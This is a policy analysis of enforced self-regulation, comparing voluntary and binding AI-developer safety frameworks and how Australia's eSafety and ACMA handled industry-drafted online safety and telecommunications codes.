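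People who want safety plans to stay voluntary also think companies should write them, but they expect companies to promise less once a court can punish a breach.

### How enforced self-regulation would work

Braithwaite wanted to use companies' knowledge of their own operations without trusting their motives. The government would compel each company to write rules for the particular risks of its business. An agency would invite comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak. It could not approve rules that fell below the legislature's minimum standards. Congress could, for example, direct the mine safety agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries in coal mines by a certain year.

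Once the agency had approved the rules, breaking them would be an offence. The company would also have to set up an internal compliance group, which would do most of the inspecting and recommend discipline for staff who broke the rules. Government inspectors would mainly audit this group to check that it was independent and tough, and make occasional spot checks. Companies too small to run a compliance group would still get ordinary government inspections, but they could copy another company's rules or choose a standard package.

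The compliance director would have to tell the agency whenever managers ignored the group's findings, and failing to do so would be a crime. Braithwaite expected most managers to give way before the director had to report them. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone. Unlawfully dumping Kepone in the James River eventually cost the company almost $30 million, or about 50 years of those profits, and its chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. An internal group with a duty to report would probably have stopped the dumping much earlier.

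### What Braithwaite expected to gain

The main benefit of binding a company to its own rules is that breaches are easier to prove. Many countries required company accounts to be "true and fair", but a company accused of breaking this rule could usually find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. A more detailed rule for all companies would have to suit both banks and backyard businesses. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency approved them, any departure would be an offence, and nobody would have to argue about what "fair" meant. The rules could be short and specific because they would only have to cover one company.

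Braithwaite also expected company rules to change faster. If researchers discovered that a chemical caused cancer, the agency could tell every company to write stricter rules at once. Willing companies would start following theirs while the agency was still arguing with the others. The agency could also let one company try a new method without having to let all its competitors do the same.

The argument that companies follow rules they helped to write is stronger here than for Australia's telecommunications code, because each company would write its own plan. But Braithwaite admitted that a company would be less committed to its plan if the agency had rejected its first draft.

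Parts of the system already existed in the United States. Mining companies wrote their own plans for holding up mine roofs, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced a Vanhoose Coal Company official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency could fine companies for departing from their oil spill plans, although it had never approved the plans and normally read them only after a spill.

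### The weaknesses Braithwaite conceded

An agency would have to approve far more rules than before. Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most plans took a couple of person-days to approve, although an innovative one could take up to 30. Nearly every AI framework would count as innovative, but only about a dozen companies have published one, so the approval workload is probably not the main obstacle in AI.

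Private negotiations with one company also attract less public attention than a national rule. Braithwaite thought local people would sometimes make up for this, as when miners' protests forced the government to withdraw its approval of roof plans. Some limits, such as the amount of coal dust in the air, should still be the same everywhere, not negotiated.

A more serious problem is that company lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any official could, and would slip in provisions whose effects the agency did not notice. Braithwaite wrote that "there can be no satisfactory answer to this criticism," except that companies find ways around every kind of rule. He suspected that short company rules would be no easier to evade than long government ones, but said only evidence could settle the question.

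Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group, because managers who could not fire its staff could still cut its travel or give it bad offices. He replied that he had seen such groups win arguments in drug companies, some of which allowed only the president to overrule quality control, and only in writing.

The design depends on an agency that can recognise a weak draft. A legislature can require mines to halve deaths because it knows how many miners die. Nobody has a comparable count for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to prevent, so minimum standards for those frameworks would be much harder to write.

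### Requiring a plan without dictating its content

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) covers a broader family of rules that includes Braithwaite's. Management-based rules require companies to plan, rather than telling them which equipment or methods to use or setting a result they must achieve. They suit problems where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one method to work everywhere. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI.

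American food safety rules require a meat processor to write a safety plan and follow it, but the government does not approve the plan in advance. The processor must list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and decide how to monitor the limits and what to do when something exceeds one. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them, but does not require them to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

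That result suggests that a non-binding plan can be useful when planning identifies safety measures that also save the company money. It gives less reason to expect such a plan to work for safeguards that only cost money.

Coglianese and Lazer also showed how forcing companies to carry out their plans could backfire. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the company. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public and costs the company $2 million, and the government will make the company adopt it:

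10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000

A company bound to its own safety plan is better off not looking for improvements, so the public loses those the company would have made voluntarily. A company that does look has a reason to hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a government that enforces plans must also require planning and be able to see how the company planned.

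Three years after rules requiring safety plans reached fish processors, most still had plans that did not comply. The Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the company's list of hazards was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could not judge whether a plan was well designed. Companies may have avoided looking for hazards that would be expensive to control, or they may just have been bad at finding them.

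Even so, salmonella became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the type of meat, although other causes may have contributed. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, later judged that such strategies deserved more attention but were not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

### Why a company might promise less

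The same reasoning applies to the wording of a promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer is deciding whether to promise not to release a model until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. The promise is worth $2 million to the developer in trust from customers, staff and governments. There is a 20% chance that a rival will come so close that waiting for the testers would cost $30 million in lost sales. The developer will then break the promise if that costs less than waiting. Breaking it costs $5 million in bad publicity if the promise is voluntary, or $15 million in publicity, fines and legal fees if it is binding.

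The developer could instead promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate". This promise impresses fewer people, so it is worth only $0.5 million, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone could show the developer had broken it.

| Promise | Value if voluntary | Value if legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for outside testers | $2m − 20% × $5m = $1m | $2m − 20% × $15m = −$1m |
| Consider testing where appropriate | $0.5m − 1% × $5m = $0.45m | $0.5m − 1% × $15m = $0.35m |

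The developer makes the ambitious promise only if it is voluntary, and otherwise makes the vague one. Larger penalties make the problem worse. If breaking the ambitious promise cost more than $30 million, a developer that had made it would always wait for the testers. Keeping the promise would then cost $6 million on average (20% × $30 million), three times what the promise is worth to the developer, so the developer would never make it.

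The voluntary promise also looks weak on these numbers. The developer makes it because breaking it has only minor consequences for it. When a rival comes close, the developer accepts the bad publicity and releases the model without waiting for outside testing. The public does get that testing the other 80% of the time, but a promise like this matters most when the developer is in a hurry.

Under Braithwaite's design, the agency would refuse the vague wording, and the penalty for having no rules would be higher than the penalty for breaking them. In the example, a breach would have to cost the developer more than $30 million, and the lack of an approved plan more than $4 million. The developer would then make the ambitious promise and keep it. A law that punishes broken promises but lets companies choose the wording has neither protection. Other industries whose own plans became binding are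 a better test of the argument than invented numbers.

### How voluntary promises have held up

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

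Companies probably kept more of their promises than these scores imply. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some signatories also do little model development. The scores measure how much an outsider can check, which is not much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks also remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

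*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 frameworks promised, not what the companies did. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

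Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. They wrote much of this when the frameworks were still voluntary, so fear of penalties cannot be the only reason the promises are vague.

Stelling and colleagues also noted that California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If the fine is the only legal cost, breaking the promise in the example would cost $6 million. The ambitious promise would then be worth $0.8 million to the developer and the vague one $0.44 million. The developer would still make the ambitious promise, but the fine would be too small to make the developer keep it.

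Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the significant changes, the developer did not explain in its account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. Counting any mention of the kind of commitment affected as disclosure lowers that figure to 30%. Developers disclosed strengthenings more often than weakenings, leaving 52% of strengthenings and 70% of weakenings unannounced on the stricter test.

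An AI model did the first round of classification, and no one else independently repeated Zhu's checks. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the 75% figure. Still, the method alone can't easily explain a gap that large, which suggests that voluntary frameworks tend to weaken over time.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

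Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

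Anthropic (2026) explained that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's view that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

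Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead it separated what it will do regardless of what its competitors do, which includes keeping its current safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also started publishing a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances.

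Anthropic's best evidence that voluntary promises work is its own earlier policy. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy had real effects, but Anthropic could afford the safeguards it put in place, and it gave up its commitment to pause without ever having had to act on it.

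Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they said it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic would also still set its own goals and judge its own progress. Some people who had thought the earlier commitment was binding had lost trust in the company, though a footnote had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones.

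Williams and Freund eventually came to support the new version because they thought it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice. They also said the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause. The same incentive makes Coglianese and Lazer's company avoid looking for costly measures, but Anthropic had it without any threat of a fine.

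By the end of May Anthropic had published three more versions. It also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. If liability weakens promises, we would expect companies to put their ambitious goals in one document and their enforceable ones in another, as Anthropic has. But Anthropic said it dropped the commitment to pause because it could not justify stopping while its competitors carried on. It did not cite fear of penalties.

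Enforced self-regulation would not solve that problem if each company could negotiate its own rules, because a company in Anthropic's position would cite its rivals and ask the agency for weaker ones. Braithwaite's minimum standards would help more, since they would apply to those rivals too. Williams and Freund made a similar point about Anthropic's reasoning, saying that if competition is the obstacle, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

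## What industry drafted and what regulators refused

If companies promise less when a court can punish them for breaking a promise, an industry's draft code should require less than its members have already promised voluntarily. That happened with the first Australian draft code for messaging services. Apple, Google, Match Group, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed voluntary principles against online child sexual abuse, which included combating newly made abuse material and investing in better tools. The draft code that the industry associations submitted in November 2022 fell short of those principles, according to eSafety's letter to the associations, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023).

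The comparison is slightly unfair to the associations. The code would have covered every messaging service in Australia, including small ones that had never endorsed the principles, and under parts of the principles, companies need only "consider" doing more. But the draft was lenient towards encrypted services, some of which were run by companies that had endorsed the principles.

### Eight drafts that fell short

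eSafety had asked for the codes in April 2022. They were to deal with the worst online material, such as child sexual abuse, pro-terror content and extreme violence. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) for the messaging standard that eSafety later wrote, the regulator moved the associations' deadline from 9 September to 18 November. The associations then submitted eight drafts, one for each section of the industry.

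In February 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the industry drafters their drafts were unlikely to pass the community safeguards test. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* reported that eSafety objected to the reporting deadlines in all eight drafts, and to the measures for detecting and removing the worst material in every draft except the one for internet providers.

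Some of the faults in the messaging draft were technical. It protected "Australian end-users", defined as people who normally live in Australia, whereas the Act covers anyone using a service there. The associations later changed the definition but kept the phrase. Reporting was a bigger problem. The draft gave most services six months to answer a request for a compliance report, and no report would have been due until 18 months after registration. eSafety wanted answers within two months.

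The most serious gaps concerned detection. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States keep databases of images that reviewers have identified as child sexual abuse. Software gives each image a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and a service can compare its users' files with the database without anyone looking at them. This finds only copies of known images. Tools for finding new images existed in 2023, but many had not been properly tested at scale.

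The table compares the messaging draft with eSafety's requests and with the standard eSafety eventually wrote (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

| Duty | Industry's draft, November 2022 | eSafety's request, February 2023 | Section of eSafety's standard on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and remove known child abuse images | Only the largest high-risk services | All high-risk services, plus encrypted and closed communication services | 19 |
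| Find and remove known pro-terror material | Only the largest high-risk services | The same wider group | 20 |
| Act when users break the service's own rules | High- and medium-risk services, for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material only | Encrypted and closed communication services too, and for all of the worst material | 14 |
| Invest in finding new abuse material | Only investment that supports compliance with the code | Continuing investment in detection itself | 21 |

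The draft's investment duty was nearly circular. Companies would have had to invest in whatever helped them comply with the code, but the code did not require most of them to detect anything. The provision in the third row left a similar gap, since an encrypted service could have banned abuse material in its terms of use and never enforced the ban.

The associations submitted new drafts on 31 March 2023, and Inman Grant praised their "significant amendments". Two months later eSafety accepted five of the eight, covering social media, internet access, app stores, hosting and equipment. One draft it refused, for websites, apps and file storage, had also improved. Inman Grant (2023), in *Statement of Preliminary Views*, had found it inadequate on five of the matters eSafety had asked the associations to address. By May it was inadequate on three, and annual reporting was no longer among them.

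### Private files and private messages

eSafety refused the code for websites, apps and file storage mainly because of the storage services, such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the refusal explains that the draft required the highest-risk websites to look for known abuse images but did not require storage services to do so. Nor did storage services have to invest in ways to disrupt the spread of abuse material. Research had found that image hosts and storage sites were the kinds of site that offenders abused most often to distribute it, sometimes just by sharing their log-in details.

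The associations deliberately left out a detection duty. eSafety had suggested one during the drafting, but the associations replied that they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

The draft also excused a storage provider from enforcing its own rules if it believed it could not review the material users reported. eSafety worried that companies would judge what they could do by how their service already worked, and would never change the design. It pointed out that a company could at least make enquiries or send the user a warning.

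The messaging code failed for a similar reason. The revised draft still did not require email services and some partially encrypted messaging services to detect known abuse material. Inman Grant called such requirements "non-negotiable".

It is unclear whether the associations left the duties out to protect their members or their members' customers, but they were willing to accept detection elsewhere. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for accepting the social media code shows that Communications Alliance and DIGI, two of the associations behind the refused drafts, had agreed that the largest social networks must look for known child abuse and pro-terror material, remove it within 24 hours of identifying it, and invest in finding new material. The associations seem to have distinguished between what people post and what they keep or send privately.

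That is a principled place to draw a line, but the argument is weaker for storage than for messages. Hash matching does not involve reading anyone's files, and some important storage services were already doing it, so the draft would have required less of them than they already did. Encrypted messages are harder because the company cannot see their contents. IJM Australia's *World-First Online Safety Codes Welcomed*, a statement by a charity that works with police and child victims in the Philippines, proposed checking images against the database on the user's own device. Many people would reasonably see that as a loss of privacy, even if the encryption stayed intact, because their phones would be inspecting their pictures on behalf of someone else.

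### What eSafety wrote instead

eSafety published drafts of its two standards on 20 November 2023, according to Global Compliance News' *Australia’s online safety regulator has released new draft industry standards*. It finished them in June 2024 and they took effect that December. The journalist Everingham, in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*, reported that one of them requires technology companies to scan cloud storage for child sexual abuse material and remove it. That was the main duty missing from the industry's draft.

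Storage services and most messaging services therefore had no code or standard on the worst material for almost 19 months after the refusal. The five codes that eSafety accepted took effect in December 2023, a year before the standards. The delay mattered because reports of child sexual abuse material to eSafety in the first three months of 2023 were 285% higher than a year earlier, although some of the rise may have come from people becoming more willing to report it.

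The industry disliked the result. In a submission on the draft standards, DIGI (2024) complained that "considerable variance" from the registered codes made compliance harder and that eSafety had often not made its reasons clear. The overlap between the codes and standards also caused some awkwardness. In its *LOG 141 Document Set* (2025), eSafety promised not to act against services that skipped their annual report under the social media code because they were about to come under the messaging standard. The added burden seems modest given that the standards closed the gap, but it would be harder on a smaller company than on Meta.

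### Search engines and generative AI

eSafety neither accepted nor refused the search engine draft in May 2023. Microsoft and Google had announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines, and the draft did not deal with the risks. A search engine that writes answers and makes pictures can create abuse material as well as find it. Inman Grant said the growth of generative AI had "caught the whole world off guard", so this gap is poor evidence of bad faith. eSafety had requested the code in April 2022, before either company's announcement.

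eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search code gives the dates of what followed. eSafety put off its decision on 31 May, the associations submitted a revision on 6 July and another on 14 August, and eSafety accepted the code on 8 September. The whole repair took just over three months.

The registered text, eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023), defines search results to include answers, summaries, images and video that AI generates. A provider must:

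- review the risk from features added since 9 March 2023, taking into account the data used to train any AI feature;
- review the risk again before launching any feature that significantly increases it;
- take appropriate steps to ensure that AI answers do not contain child sexual abuse material;
- make clear, where relevant, when a user is interacting with AI;
- research ways to help users identify deepfakes.

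Many of these duties combine "must" with "appropriate steps", which is firmer than "should" but leaves much room for dispute over which steps are appropriate. The code's advice on how to carry them out is explicitly not binding.

The code also applies only to search engines, including AI tools built into them. Other AI tools fall under whichever other code or standard fits them best. From December 2024, eSafety's own standards covered AI tools that could generate the worst material. Neither the search code nor those standards dealt with a chatbot that had a sexual conversation with a ten-year-old.

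### The second round and the chatbots

In July 2024 eSafety asked for another set of codes, to protect children from pornography, violent content and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Much of this material is legal for adults. The drafts were due on 19 December, but eSafety granted several extensions so the industry could take account of other new rules, including Australia's minimum age for social media accounts. The associations submitted nine drafts in February and March 2025. In April Inman Grant wrote that none met the test, and gave the associations until 20 May to try again.

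On 27 June eSafety registered the codes for search engines, internet providers and business hosting services. Search engines must check the ages of account holders and show safety messages to people who search for suicide or self-harm methods. Inman Grant asked for changes to the remaining six codes. eSafety said she particularly wanted stronger protections on AI companions and chatbots, because school nurses had reported children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with them, sometimes in sexual conversations. She said she would write standards if the changes were not good enough.

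The associations made enough changes for eSafety to register all six on 9 September. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes the main duties:

- App stores must ensure that apps have suitable age ratings, and check a user's age before supplying an app rated 18+.
- Pornography sites, and other services whose purpose includes distributing high-impact content, must use age checks to keep children out.
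- Companion chatbots and other generative AI services come under the codes, which are meant to keep children out of sexually explicit conversations and away from encouragement to harm themselves.

A website or app's duties depend on its category. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) treats general-purpose and business services as low risk without requiring them to assess themselves, but it requires an assessment from most services with high-impact content. A companion chatbot sold for sexual role-play looks much more like a high-impact service than a general-purpose one.

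This is the strongest argument for sending a draft back. eSafety publicly raised the chatbot problem in June and registered codes that dealt with it eleven weeks later. Inman Grant called the outcome evidence that "a co-regulatory approach can be successful". But Digital Policy Alert's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* records that the new messaging code took effect only on 9 March 2026, 20 months after eSafety's request, and companion apps spread quickly in the meantime.

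Some critics thought the codes went too far. The age checks for search engines caused a backlash, and in August 2025 the Senate referred the search code to a committee. In a statement defending the process, eSafety explained that Parliament can strike down a standard but not a code written by industry. When eSafety refused a draft code and wrote a standard instead, Parliament therefore gained the power to reject the rules. People who worry about censorship might well prefer the regulator's standards for that reason.

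### The telecommunications code

The telecommunications industry had more time but less success. It began consulting on a new consumer code in May 2023, at about the time many consumer organisations walked out. Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACMA finally rejects self-regulatory telco Code, moves to direct regulation* dates their departure to nearly three years before March 2026. The industry association submitted a final draft on 19 May 2025, so it wrote much of the text without many of the groups that could have warned it about customers' likely objections.

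Communications Alliance's *New consumer protections to hold telcos to account for sales practices* presented the new draft as an answer to complaints about selling. It extended the rules on advertising and on helping customers before and after a sale, added checks for signs that a customer could not afford a plan, and provided remedies for people whom a company had misled. On 24 October ACMA refused the draft because of weak protections in four areas:

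- responsible selling;
- credit assessments;
- disconnection;
- information about mobile coverage.

The association had just advertised improvements in two of these areas, selling and credit. ACMA had told it of serious concerns about the selling rules more than a year earlier. A misunderstanding about what ACMA wanted is therefore a poor explanation for the text submitted in May 2025, though it could explain a weak first attempt in 2023.

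ACMA thought the draft was better than the 2019 code, but refusing it left the 2019 code on the register, so customers kept the weaker protections. ACMA therefore also issued a formal notice that the 2019 code was deficient. The association then had 30 days to fix it, the shortest period the law allows, after which ACMA could start on a standard.

The association's redraft was a further improvement. ACCAN's *Last-gasp industry changes aren't enough* (2025) reported that the consumer groups agreed it was better but called the changes "too little, too late" and asked ACMA to reject it. In March 2026 ACMA announced that it still had no code it could register and would write a standard.

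The March 2026 decision was based on more than the draft. ACMA had already moved the rules on complaint handling, financial hardship and domestic violence into standards, and its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, also cited network outages, failed emergency calls and customers' greater dependence on their phones. A somewhat stronger redraft might still have failed, so the decision is weaker evidence about the quality of industry drafting than the refusal five months earlier, which was based on the text.

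ACMA had not made the standard as of its June quarterly report, *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). It had started the process, which includes a public consultation, under section 125 of the Telecommunications Act. The 2019 code remains in force until the standard takes effect.

### How long the drafting took

| Process | Event | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first round (request in April 2022) | Industry submits eight drafts | November 2022 | 7 |
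| | eSafety accepts five and refuses two | May 2023 | 14 |
| | eSafety accepts the search code | September 2023 | 17 |
| | Accepted codes take effect, except search | December 2023 | 20 |
| | eSafety's two standards take effect | December 2024 | 32 |
| Online, second round (request in July 2024) | Industry submits nine drafts | February–March 2025 | 7–8 |
| | eSafety accepts three codes | June 2025 | 11–12 |
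| | eSafety accepts the other six | September 2025 | 14 |
| Telecommunications (review from May 2023) | Industry submits its draft | May 2025 | 24 |
| | ACMA refuses it | October 2025 | 29 |
| | ACMA decides to write a standard | March 2026 | 34 |
| | Standard still not made | June 2026 | 37 |

eSafety's standards arrived a year after the industry's codes, but the Act requires eSafety to ask for a code first, so it could not begin until the industry had failed to produce an acceptable one. The standards took effect almost 19 months after that refusal, while the first accepted codes took effect 20 months after the original request. Both figures include about six months' notice for companies. eSafety also had the industry's drafts to work from, which must have helped, so I would call the two about equally fast.

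 Neither kind of rule met the Online Safety Act's targets of six and twelve months.

The industry was clearly faster at fixing codes. Changing the search code took three months, and the chatbot changes took less, because everyone already agreed on most of the text and the associations accepted the changes. Where they did not, as with file storage and phone sales, further drafting mostly caused delay.

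### Why the first drafts were weak

eSafety initially found all 17 online drafts inadequate, eight in the first round and nine in the second. It eventually accepted 15 of them. No draft became law in a form that the regulator thought too weak, so in that sense the safeguard worked.

The threat of refusal did much less to improve the first drafts. By the second round, the associations had seen eSafety refuse two codes and write its own standards, yet they still submitted nine drafts that failed. The theory behind the enforcement pyramid predicts better first drafts.

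The likely reason is that a weak first draft cost them very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty would cost an association's members $10 million a year, and that there is a 20% chance that the regulator will not insist on it. Leaving it out of the first draft is then worth:

20% × $10 million = $2 million a year

If the regulator insists and the redraft takes six months, the members still save $5 million by starting late. The association risks losing control of the text only if it keeps refusing after the regulator has explained what it wants. A regulator could remove this incentive by rejecting weak drafts outright, but it would also have lost the search code, which needed only about three more months of work.

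A less damning explanation is that eSafety decided what counted as adequate, and a regulator in a negotiation has a reason to call the first offer too low. Some of eSafety's requests in 2025 also concerned chatbots that had only recently become popular with children. This explanation is weaker for telecommunications, where the ombudsman and the competition regulator had separately reached the same view as ACMA.

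The law also required eSafety to accept or refuse each code as a whole. Inman Grant pointed out in eSafety's *LOG 129 Document Set* (2025) that she could neither write an industry code nor change one. eSafety agreed with the general structure of the websites code and objected mainly to the clauses on file storage, but it had to refuse the whole text and start again. If it could have amended single clauses, the storage duty might have taken effect a year earlier. The associations would probably object that a regulator with that power would in effect be writing the code itself.

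## How Australia's telecommunications codes were enforced

Between January 2010 and June 2023, Australia's telecommunications regulator, ACMA, won only three court penalties against phone and internet companies for breaking the main rules that protect customers. None of the three was for breaching an industry code.

Those figures come from *The Enforcement of Telecommunications Consumer Protections* (Lee, Wilding and colleagues, 2024), which counts the actions that ACMA made public under six codes, including the telecommunications consumer code, and under a selection of standards and statutory rules. The consumer body ACCAN commissioned the study from the University of Technology Sydney, and ACMA's staff commented on a draft.

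### Thirteen years of warnings

ACMA took 502 actions against 309 companies in that period.

| Action | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | 296 | Tells a company that it has broken a rule |
| Direction to comply | 119 | Orders a company to obey a code |
| Remedial direction | 41 | Orders a company to take particular steps, such as hiring an auditor, after it breaks a standard or statutory rule |
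| Infringement notice | 24 | Demands a fine, which the company can pay to avoid a penalty case in court |
| Enforceable undertaking | 17 | Records a company's promise, which a court can enforce |
| Court penalty | 3 | Fines a company, and sometimes its director |
| Other | 2 | One injunction and one deed of agreement |

More than four in five of these actions were warnings or directions to comply, which carry no fine themselves. The infringement notices and court penalties totalled A$7.2 million, or about A$535,000 a year across the whole industry.

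The busiest year was 2013–14, when a single audit produced 95 warnings. Excluding those warnings, ACMA took 164 actions in the five years to June 2018 and 211 in the next five. It also used infringement notices, remedial directions and undertakings more often, which Lee and colleagues thought could be a sign of stronger enforcement.

Fines have grown much faster since then. Between September 2023 and September 2024, ACMA collected close to A$7 million, nearly as much as in the previous thirteen and a half years. Optus later paid another A$12 million for failures connected with its national outage in November 2023. But ACMA still treated code breaches much as before, issuing 20 directions to comply with codes and 12 formal warnings in the year to September 2024.

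The public record has large gaps, so nobody outside ACMA can tell how many suspected breaches it looked at and dropped. ACMA does not have to publish its investigations, and it rarely publishes one that finds no breach. It can also keep a breach private if it thinks publication would be against the public interest, and many of its older reports have disappeared from its website. In 2009–10 it recorded 159 matters about consumers and code compliance, of which 21 became formal investigations and five ended in a finding of breach. Few other years have comparable figures, because ACMA kept changing what it counted in its annual reports.

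ACMA's quarterly reports cover the years since, but they describe selected outcomes and do not sort them by type of rule. In the nine months to March 2026, ACMA finished 12 investigations and 91 compliance assessments, which are often a first check before an investigation.

### Why code breaches cost less

ACMA's options depended on which kind of rule a company had broken.

| Kind of rule | What ACMA could do after a first breach | Maximum court penalty for a company | Court penalties, 2010 to June 2023 |
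|---|---|---|---|
| Registered code | Issue a warning or a direction to comply | None for the breach itself; A$250,000 for disobeying the direction | None |
| Industry standard | Issue a warning, infringement notice or remedial direction, accept an undertaking, or go to court | A$250,000 | None |
| Statutory rules for providers, including those that ACMA or the minister makes | The same, but with infringement notices only for certain rules | Up to A$10 million | Three, totalling A$1.1 million |

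Two of the three court cases were against companies that had ignored the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman. The third began when one TPG customer could not reach Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. ACMA investigated, found that TPG had broken a rule on emergency calls and went straight to court. The court fined TPG A$400,000 in April 2014.

The small internet provider SpinTel has broken both an industry code and an industry standard, with different consequences. ACMA found in June 2022 that SpinTel had broken the consumer code by advertising mobile plans as "unlimited" when they were not, and directed it to comply. When SpinTel broke an industry standard on checking customers' identities before moving their numbers to another company, it paid A$59,400 and gave an 18-month undertaking, according to ACMA's *About our investigations*.

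The gap was larger for Telstra. In 2023 ACMA found that Telstra had restricted or suspended the services of 5,410 customers without the five working days' notice that the code required. For 1,030 of them the problem lasted 31 days on average. Telstra received a warning. In 2026 it paid A$277,200 over 15 SIM swaps, in which a fraudster has a victim's phone number moved to a new SIM card. ACMA's *Telstra pays $277K after consumer fraud losses* reports that Telstra's staff had skipped the required identity checks. The two cases are not equally serious, since SIM-swap fraud can empty a bank account and Telstra blamed the missing notices on a system error. Even so, these outcomes give a company a stronger financial reason to improve its identity checks than its disconnection notices.

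### One failure under two rules

The mobile company Lycamobile is the clearest example of the two-step route because it broke an industry code and a statutory rule at the same time. Both concern the customer details that phone companies must supply to the Integrated Public Number Database, which emergency services use to find callers who cannot say where they are.

| Date | Under the statutory rules | Under the code |
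|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2020 | ACMA finds that Lycamobile broke them | ACMA finds that Lycamobile broke it |
| January 2021 | Remedial direction, on checking prepaid customers' identities | Direction to comply |
| March 2021 | Lycamobile receives a notice for A$604,800 | No penalty available |
| May 2021 | Lycamobile gives an undertaking | |
| December 2021 | ACMA opens a second investigation | ACMA opens a second investigation |
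| February 2022 | ACMA finds new breaches | ACMA finds that Lycamobile disobeyed the direction |
| 13 May 2022 | Notice for A$26,640 for disobeying the remedial direction | Notice for A$159,840 for disobeying the direction to comply |

ACMA fined Lycamobile under the statute about four months after its first finding, and under the code after 17 months. It could use the code only because Lycamobile's failures continued. If the company had fixed its records in early 2021, it would have paid nothing for breaking the code.

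ACMA penalised Lycamobile A$13,320 for each of 12 breaches of the direction, the maximum for a single breach under an infringement notice. Lycamobile had missed several deadlines, including some it had proposed itself, but ACMA did not take the company to court. It warned that court action could come next.

### Steps that ACMA chose not to take

Under the two-step route, ACMA could not fine a company for its first code breach, but this does not explain why it so often issued a warning when it could have issued a direction. Only a direction puts a company at risk of a penalty, so a company that breaks a code again after a warning still can't be fined. Warning a company first therefore adds a third step to the process.

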